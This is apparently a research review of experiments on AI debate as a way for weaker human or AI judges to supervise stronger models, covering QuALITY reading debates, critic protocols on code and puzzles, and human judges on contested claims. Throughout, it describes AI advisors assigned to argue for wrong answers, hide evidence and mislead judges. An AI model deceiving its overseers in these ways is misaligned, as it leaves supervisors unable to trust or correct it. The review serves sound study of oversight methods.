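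These arguments didn't respond to each other, so Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need rebuttals. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten new writers attacked the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32 who had taken part in a pilot, had five minutes for each verdict and could abstain. At first the payments made it worthwhile to answer when a judge was at least 60 percent sure. The researchers later raised this to 75 percent. These are the results after the rebuttals:

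| Confidence needed to answer | What the judge had, besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a significant effect on accuracy. With only 16 judges, a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result.

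### Human debaters and human judges

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, removed the time limit, and let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop. Nineteen people took part, most of them as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. The participants also judged debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 argued.

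| Advisors | Protocol | Sessions | Judging accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 77–89% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 64–82% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 68–86% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 70–88% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals based on the number of sessions. They are somewhat too narrow because the same people judged many sessions and some questions came up more than once.

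The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy with human advisors is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). A further analysis that allowed for differences in judges' skill gave p = 0.049. The gap could have lost significance if judges had decided a few questions differently, so the result is encouraging but would be weak evidence if nobody had repeated the experiment.

The table also suggests that as advisors become more skilled, judges become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. When experienced human debaters replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy. This pattern would be encouraging for using debate on very capable systems, but neither change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

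GPT-4 was particularly unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it defended the right one. Its arguments for wrong answers were often bad enough to reveal the deception, while its honest arguments left judges unsure. It also wasted quotations on repetition. In its debates, 35 percent of the quoted material had already been quoted, compared with 3 percent in human debates. On the question about Pashkov, both GPT-4 debaters opened with the line about a disturbance near the United States, even though one of them was arguing that he wanted a scapegoat.

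Michael and colleagues also read the sessions with human advisors in which the judge was wrong. There were only about 25 such debates and 25 such consultancies, so each percentage is based on few cases. In 52 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge hadn't managed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46 percent of the failed debates, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. In 33 percent, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge.

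The researchers expect more skilled advisors to worsen the first problem, because they would hide evidence better, and to reduce the second, because they would find more evidence. But more skilled dishonest debaters would also argue better, and the researchers say only further experiments can show which improvement matters more.

### AI debaters and the effect of persuasion

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and ran a much larger experiment between November 2023 and January 2024. Debates lasted three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a lone consultant could write up to 300. In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants.

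The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy, because a supervisor without an answer key couldn't measure it. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
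| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

*Quanta Magazine* gave 54 percent as the language model's accuracy without debate, but the paper reports that figure for consultancy. Unaided, the model did no better than chance, as expected if it hadn't memorized the stories. The 60 percent for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice. The researchers didn't test people who could read the story, so the 89 percent for that group comes from the original QuALITY work and is probably too low for the more strictly selected questions used here.

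The 953 human verdicts were split roughly evenly between debates and consultancies. If the verdicts were all independent, the confidence intervals for accuracy would be about 85 to 91 percent for debate and 74 to 81 percent for consultancy. The true intervals are wider because about ten judges considered each question under each protocol. Even so, this is better evidence than a single comparison with p = 0.04. The team had run several smaller experiments earlier with other questions and instructions, and judges were more accurate with debate in every one that compared the two protocols. The language model also remained more accurate with debate on a larger set of 400 questions.

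Confident verdicts in debates were more reliable. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts below 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the verdicts remained, and 94 percent of those were right. But in Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. The language model judge was also overconfident, and it sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

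#### Choosing the most persuasive argument

The paper claims that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument (16 in the main test). A second model, which like the judge hadn't read the story, compared each version with a dummy opponent that only said its own answer was better. The debater then used the version that this model rated most convincing.

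The researchers built 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and had them compete in a tournament. Each debater argued both sides of the questions, so its Elo rating measured how well it persuaded the judge overall. The researchers could calculate this rating without knowing the right answers. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Stronger debaters were more persuasive on both sides, but the improvement was greater when they argued for the right answer. With consultants, choosing more persuasive arguments helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, so accuracy fell.

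The quotations may explain the difference. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and an honest debater usually has better passages to choose from. In a debate, if a dishonest advisor selects evidence cleverly, the opponent can quote what was left out.

The trend doesn't show what stronger pressure to win would do. The best predictor of a debater's rating was which model it used, so the comparison is partly between models that understand the stories well and models that understand them poorly. Choosing the best of 16 drafts applies much less pressure than repeatedly training a model to win. The models had been trained to be honest and helpful, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

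The results with human judges gave some support to the trend. Humans judged debates less accurately with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any experiment with GPT-4 models. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, even though the AI judges had rated one 139 points above the other. People and models apparently find different things persuasive, which is a reason for caution about replacing human judges with AI judges.

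### Why both sets of results can be right

Parrish and colleagues found that arguments didn't help, while the next two groups found that debate clearly helped on the same kind of question. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better because the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, but couldn't read the story. The last difference looks the most important.

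More turns don't seem to improve judges' accuracy much. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models. Questions from the judge may also matter less than one would expect, since Khan and colleagues' human judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript.

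Parrish and colleagues' time limits were artificial, but giving judges 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference in pilots for the one-turn study. In the two-turn study, the arguments didn't help even when judges had five minutes. Differences in feedback don't match the differences in results either. Judges in the one-turn study and in Michael and colleagues' study learned after every question whether they had been right. Khan and colleagues' judges got no feedback after their initial training but had the highest accuracy.

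Verified quotations are more revealing, because the early judges also had them. In the one-turn study, judges could click on a snippet to see it in the story. The comparison group also had snippets chosen by both writers, and these alone raised accuracy. The study could therefore test only whether the writers' prose added anything to evidence from both sides.

The later experiments compared debate with conditions in which the judge had much less evidence. An unaided judge had none, and a judge in a consultancy had only what one advisor chose to show. Debate gave the judge evidence for both answers along with the advisors' written arguments, so debate's gain could come from either. If evidence from both sides helps a great deal and the arguments add little, we would expect no effect in the early experiments and a large one in the later ones.

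Khan and colleagues varied what an AI judge saw of debates between AI debaters. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it also saw the debaters' arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding arguments lowered accuracy because free prose made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead the judge. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because they make debates easier for people to read.

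This supports the explanation well, although nobody has run the same test with human judges. A debater's own words can also tell the judge things that a quotation can't. In the debate about Pashkov, the phrase "fat little Russian" meant nothing to the judge until the honest debater explained who the man was and what he was doing.

### Help with finding evidence

If this is right, debate helped mainly by showing the judge the decisive passages. In the human debates, judges saw an average of only 3.5 percent of the story, or just under 1,000 characters, and that was usually enough. *L-Eval* (2023), which introduced a set of tests for models that read long texts, reused some of the QuALITY questions and found that most questions could be solved by extracting paragraphs from the story.

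When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81 percent of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67 percent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26 percent of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation.

Finding evidence is still useful. Suppose an AI system has produced ten thousand pages of records, and one entry shows that it ignored an instruction. A supervisor who could understand that entry might never find it, and a lone advisor with something to hide wouldn't point it out. A second advisor who gains by exposing the first has a reason to look for it. Unlike with an ordinary search tool, the judge doesn't have to know what to search for.

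But a quotation may not be enough for a judge who lacks the relevant skill. Suppose two advisors disagree about the product of a chemical reaction, and each quotes a genuine textbook rule that supports its answer. A chemist would know which rule applies, but an untrained judge would have no good way to choose. The advisors could explain further, but the judge would then be relying on their explanations again, which no program can verify by matching them against a text.

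Khan and colleagues had already tried debate without a hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than the model answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also had GPT-4 debaters argue to a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement. They suspected that the weaker model couldn't reason well enough about the arguments. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

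The researchers recommended QuALITY partly because of these failures. A judge who can't see the story has to rely on the debate, and a long story usually contains something to quote for either answer, so models were less likely to give up when defending the wrong one. These are sensible reasons for the choice, but they mean that the best results come from a setting the researchers favoured because debate worked there, so those results don't show how often debate would work elsewhere.

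Michael and colleagues defend the hidden text as a stand-in for knowledge that a judge can't access. People who supervise a system that knows far more than they do can't absorb everything it knows, so they have to decide from the small part that the debaters choose to bring up. In this respect, hiding the story resembles future supervision more closely than letting the judge skim it, as Parrish and colleagues did.

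This is a good defence when the system's advantage is having read more, but a weaker one when its advantage is better reasoning. Both groups accept that they tested only a gap in information. Michael and colleagues add that some knowledge may be impossible to convey in a debate. There may be no short passage that proves an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from thousands of examples, and the expert may be unable to explain it.

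The AI results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo date from 2023, and they were weak at lying and at reading long stories, which affected the scores. Kenton and colleagues, and later Elasky and colleagues, tested whether debate can do more than reveal evidence by giving an AI judge the whole problem, with no hidden text.

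## Experiments in which an AI judge sees the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, and in six of them the judge saw the whole problem. They took 128 questions from each set, used AI models in every role, and made about five million model calls.

Three of the sets hide a text from the judge: QuALITY, BoolQ (whose questions are about Wikipedia articles), and an altered GPQA in which only the debaters see an expert's explanation of the right answer. The judge sees everything the debaters see in the other six, which are ordinary GPQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems, logic puzzles, and college-level questions with images. Every question offers one right answer and one wrong one. In the mathematics set, both options are short programs, one of which calculates the wrong result. In the logic set, the wrong option is the correct chain of reasoning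 with its statements negated, so that "is" becomes "is not".

Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat assigned consultancy in all three task families, but comparing debate with the judge working alone is more informative.

| Judge | Debate against the judge alone, text hidden | Debate against the judge alone, nothing hidden |
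|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The last column covers the five text-only sets. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, and debate made no significant difference on the image questions (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro could not benefit from hearing copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength are therefore the best test of weak supervision. One of them improved slightly, but the improvement would probably not be statistically significant after correcting for the testing of four judges.

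The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from the logic set and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted in whatever way suited its answer.

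Small changes to the procedure hardly helped. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and showing them worked examples made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either lowered accuracy or had no clear effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges made less use of the debaters' better reasoning when they wrote out their own. They also point out that developers tune models to answer questions directly and may never train them to judge a debate, so training in judging might improve the results.

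### Advisors who choose their side

Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies in which the model defended its own answer, then selected debates in the same way. In this *open debate*, one debater defends the answer the model would have given, and the opponent must defend the other.

Judges in open consultancy were about equally likely to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong, so Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was close to zero. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the debater had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

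The protocol with the higher overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the advisor is wrong. Open consultancy was more accurate on the hidden-text questions, where the advisor was right most often. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, while the weaker judges did worse in open debate. These included the image questions, where the advisor was right only 71 percent of the time. A developer training a model on these verdicts might still prefer debate, because if a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, its verdicts don't reward the model for correcting its mistakes.

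### Stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, as Khan's group had found on QuALITY. The five debaters were the four models above and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that picked the best of four drafts. Each debater gave a single speech, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged.

All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. On the hidden-text sets, stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. When the judge could see the whole problem, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. The debaters' skill may have mattered less because a judge who can read the problem depends less on what they say. In this setting, the advantage of defending the right answer didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill, so the encouraging trend on QuALITY may not extend far beyond that dataset.

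The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers speculate that judges favour models from their own family.

### A critic who may agree

Debaters in these experiments always had to disagree, even when one of them had no sensible argument to make. Elasky and colleagues removed that requirement. In their format, a proposer offers a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge accepts or rejects the solution. The judge sees the problem and the proposed answer throughout.

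The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

Faulty labels badly distorted the comparison in their earlier attempt with another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench. Debate appeared to raise the judge's false positive rate to 90 percent, from 30 percent when the judge saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name, which no file system allows. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

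The researchers ran five pairs of models on the data they kept. The gains in the table compare debate with open consultancy and are measured in macro-F1, which weighs right and wrong answers equally.

| Task | Advisor and judge | Advisor solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
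| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The first three gains are large. But debate uses an extra model, so the researchers also tested the judge with two independent consultants on the code problems. The second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by almost six points.

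#### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three pairs that gained, judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. The false acceptance rate, calculated from the paper's counts, fell from about 61 to 33 percent for the Qwen pair, from 49 to 22 percent for Gemini, and from 70 to 47 percent for Opus. By these counts, the Opus judge rejected about three in ten wrong answers in consultancy, although the researchers have said elsewhere that it accepted every answer. The judges rejected fewer than 5 percent of right answers under either protocol.

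These are useful reductions, but an Opus judge who has heard from a critic still accepts nearly half of the wrong answers.

On the puzzles, a consultant's explanation tended to make the judge accept more solutions, both correct and incorrect. When the Gemini judge saw only the proposed answer, it wrongly rejected 13 of 120 solutions and wrongly accepted 16. After also hearing the consultant, it wrongly rejected one and wrongly accepted 22. An explanation helps a judge follow a correct solution, but it can make an incorrect one look reasonable. A critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as a square in the grid that breaks the pattern.

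In the three pairs that gained, leaving out everything after the critic's first message changed the judge's verdict on only 1 to 6 percent of questions. With the Gemini models, the critique and verdict cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for a debate.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

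To test the first part, the paper compares the judge's verdict when it sees only the proposed answer with the critic's decision to agree or disagree. Calculated from the published results, the critic's macro-F1 was higher than the judge's by roughly 19 points for the larger Qwen pair, 18 for Gemini, 12 for Opus and less than one for the smaller Qwen pair. The gpt-oss critic scored about six points lower than its judge, although the paper calls this gap only slightly negative.

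Solo solve rates predict this lead poorly. Qwen3.5-122B solves only 8.5 percentage points more of the code problems than its judge, but its critic had the largest lead. In every pair, the advisor was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Debate still made no difference in two of the pairs, so this ability is not enough on its own.

For the second part, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In debates, judges in the three successful pairs had done so in 91 to 100 percent of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates, and the small Qwen judge checked in 67 percent of consultancies and 53 percent of debates. These two judges apparently checked less because they had the critic's opinion. The drop for gpt-oss is so large that it would remain even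 if Opus's figures were somewhat off.

One of the published debates illustrates the difference. A program had to build a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a requested total, but it accepted totals that no tree can have. The Qwen judge first approved the program after working through the examples in the problem statement. When the critic explained what the smallest possible total was, the judge made up a three-node example, worked through it, and rejected the program.

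In the other debate, a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The gpt-oss critic pointed to that input but misstated the program's output. The judge responded with a table in which the program handles 0 as a special case and prints the right answer. The program has no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99 percent confidence.

### Testing the explanation

The first part of the explanation is that a judge who simply adopts the critic's opinion gets the critic's score, and so improves whenever the critic is better. In the three successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of their critics. A judge who checked carefully should sometimes catch the critic's mistakes and score higher than the critic, but there is little sign of that here. The researchers have since said that much of the gain probably comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge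 largely accepts without checking.

A judge can become more accurate by following a better critic, but this depends on the critic being honest, and these critics had no incentive to mislead.

Five pairs is also a small sample, and the three successful pairs include the strongest models in the study. Only the Gemini and Claude models got the puzzles, and only the open models got the code, so the type of task varied along with the models. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no useful lead and the judge did less checking, so we can't tell which mattered. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe their explanation as a hypothesis.

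A better test comes from experiments that kept the code debates the same and changed only the judge. Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the critic, replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, and both models were also tried with simpler instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Open consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
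| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

As the judge gets better at working without a critic, the score under consultancy rises while the score under debate hardly changes. We would expect this if the critic mainly makes up for what the judge can't do alone. This pattern supports the first part of the explanation much better than a comparison of five unrelated pairs does.

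The same results halve the headline gain for the Qwen pair. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to look for an input that breaks the program. This sometimes led the judge to invent faults. In one debate, it rejected a correct program over an error that the previous line of code would have prevented, although the proposer and critic both thought the program was right. The researchers therefore treat seven points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They didn't try the simpler instructions on the puzzles, so it's unknown whether the other two large gains would also shrink. The simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

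In later experiments on mathematics problems, the judge in the gpt-oss pair did score higher after a debate (0.746) than after a consultancy (0.682). But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer, so debate only avoided the harm done by the consultant's speeches. Comparing debate with consultancy alone would not have shown this.

Developers could use the explanation to decide whether to adopt debate. They would measure how well the critic and the judge each recognise correct solutions to a sample of problems with known answers, and adopt debate only if the critic is clearly better. That is sensible for code, but it requires an answer key, and people most want a critic's help on tasks that have none.

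The type of task also affects how easily a critic can mislead by accident. The critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in less than 2 percent of the puzzle debates but 3 to 11 percent of the code debates. An invented rule for a puzzle usually fails on one of the worked examples, whereas a mistaken account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who can't run it. False objections to an experimental design would presumably be even harder to spot, but these experiments didn't test any.

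### Letting the advisors settle it

If weak judges do little more than adopt a stronger model's view, it might be better to have the advisors work out a shared answer first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a protocol in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each identifies the point their disagreement depends on, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

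Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two other expert-level tests. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, as advisors, and kept only the questions on which exactly one advisor in a pair was right. This left 620 questions, divided between the two pairs. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
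|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two advisors | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each advisor | 57.0% |
| The advisors' attempt to agree | 62.1% |
| The better advisor's own first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

One of the two advisors was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would score 50 percent. On average, judges did no better than that with debate, and they scored higher when the advisors never replied to each other. Accuracy varied widely, though. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate reached 69 percent for one pair of advisors on GPQA but fell to about 33 percent for both pairs on the hardest test. That is worse than chance, so the debates on those questions were misleading the judge.

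The collaborative protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the judge contributed very little. The advisors reached agreement on at least 96 percent of questions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. The 62.1 percent score therefore mostly measures how well the two advisors settle their disagreements. It is also slightly lower than the score for trusting the better advisor, though a supervisor would have to know which one that was.

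The gain was largest for the weakest judges. For more capable judges with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate did about three points better than the collaborative protocol. A capable judge apparently benefits from seeing two conflicting arguments, and loses that benefit if the advisors agree on an answer first.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisors are honest, and say that both protocols are vulnerable if they are not. The collaborative protocol gives the judge less protection against a dishonest advisor, because if that advisor persuades the other to accept a wrong answer, neither will argue against it. The question set also excludes every case in which both models initially gave the same wrong answer. A judge who always accepts an answer the advisors agree on would get all of those questions wrong.

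### From AI judges to human judges

The judge in these experiments is an AI, as it would be for a developer who trains models on AI feedback. For readers interested in human supervision, the AI is a substitute for a human judge, and some of the findings depend on that substitution much more than others.

The quality of the advisors' arguments depends least on who is judging. The choice of judge has little effect on whether a critic can find the faulty input in a program, or on the share of correct programs to which it wrongly objects. An experimenter can measure both with AI judges or with no judge, and expect the results to hold when a person judges.

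In the logic debates, honest debaters often exposed the flaw, but the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, still reached the wrong answer. An attentive person might have seen the point at once, in which case the AI result understates how much debate can help people. But a person who can't read code may be no better than the gpt-oss judge at checking a claim about what a program prints for an input of 0, and may be just as willing to accept the claim without checking it. Neither the weak results of 2024 nor the larger gains of 2026 are therefore strong evidence about whether debate works with human judges.

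*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that people and models can respond differently to debate. When both judged debates between copies of one model, people became more accurate, while the results for AI judges were mixed.

Elasky and colleagues' explanation would be fairly easy to test on people. Experimenters could ask one group of non-programmers to accept or reject a set of programs unaided, and a second group to judge the same programs with a single critique, then compare both groups' accuracy with the critic's. If the second group only matched the critic, they would probably be deferring to it, as the models seem to have done. If their accuracy was higher, they would have caught some of the critic's mistakes.

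## Human judges who already hold a view

Most people who judged debates about QuALITY stories started with close to 50 percent confidence in either answer, but on many questions that matter, judges already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks as an example of one that a person with sound general beliefs may still misjudge. Someone who believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may reject this claim because it sounds like an argument against masks.

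A judge who was right all along can make a protocol look effective when it did nothing. A judge who is wrong and won't budge can make it look useless, however good the arguments were. Comparing each judge's verdicts before and after the arguments reveals both problems. If a share a of judges start out right, a share h of those abandon the right answer, and a share c of the others adopt it, then

final accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

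Accuracy rises only if a is below c / (c + h). Suppose 10 percent of the judges who are right change their minds (h = 0.1), as do 40 percent of those who are wrong (c = 0.4). The protocol then raises accuracy in a group that starts below 80 percent and lowers it in one that starts above, so the choice of judges can decide whether the experiment succeeds.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus is man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The participants judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as a single consultant whose side the researchers chose at random. The advisors could cite web pages from a collection that included real misinformation,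 and the judges couldn't open the pages. Each protocol produced 448 sessions. The two middle columns of percentages below are derived from the published results.

| Judges | Protocol | Right at the start | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 13% | 43% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 36% | 42% | 55.9% |
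| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 17% | 46% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 25% | 49% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. In the abstract, the researchers instead compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, and report differences of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The difference is larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the difference in how the two groups responded to the protocols (p = 0.13).

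Consultants corrected about as many wrong answers as debaters did, but the two protocols differed in how often they talked judges out of right answers. Mainstream judges were especially easy to persuade. They accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers that a consultant defended, compared with 53 percent for sceptics, and 86 percent of the right ones, compared with 82 percent for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific institutions also trust an AI that cites sources, but the experiment didn't test this.

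Judges did change their minds, but a strong opinion made correction harder. In debates, judges who were wrong but had confidence of 40 percent or less switched to the right answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for those who were wrong and more than 70 percent confident.

The judges' stated confidence was also more useful after debate. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying "50 percent".

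The comparison has a serious weakness, which is that the debate judges were a selected group. All 68 participants judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They didn't know much more, since accuracy before the arguments was 63 percent in the debate sessions and 61 percent in the consultancies, but careful people may get more out of an argument. Selection could account for some of the ten-point difference in final accuracy between the protocols (70.1 percent for debate and 60.0 percent for consultancy), but it cannot easily explain the seven-point rise within the debates.

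### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of practice by giving each person only one question. They also chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Participants first picked one of two general statements about a topic, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people who picked the true statement and the false one, and dropped surplus responses at random where necessary.

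Participants then answered a narrower question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before losing interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds. The debater defending the false answer had to stay consistent with the false general statement, so here it argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

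The study analysed answers from 507 people in five conditions. With a single judge and a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The appendix gives group sizes of 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the number of right answers rose from 38 to 53 in debate and fell from 41 to 39 in consultancy.

The results are good evidence that debate changed minds in the right direction. Nineteen judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one and only four moved the other way, a difference that stays significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). But the final accuracy of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing, because its 95 percent Wilson interval (47 to 67 percent) includes 50. The judges started below chance, so just over half of their 16-point gain only brought them up to 50 percent.

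The different starting points also affect the comparison with consultancy. The changes in accuracy differ by 18.8 points, but the groups were already 9.9 points apart before anyone had read an argument. Their final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24, so these two groups alone aren't enough to establish that judges end up more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The consultancy group also had 48 people with the true general belief and 32 with the false one, instead of an even split, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate.

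#### A larger sample from the same study

Another 232 people read a debate and gave a second answer on their own, then discussed the question with others. Until the discussion, they did the same task as the 92 judges above.

| Judges who read a debate | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
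| Later discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The interval for all 324 judges runs from 53 to 64 percent, which excludes chance. This is a better basis for a conclusion than the headline result, although it suggests a gain of about ten points instead of 16. The lead over consultancy remains uncertain because only 80 people judged consultancies. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 verdicts under each protocol to reliably detect a ten-point difference in final accuracy.

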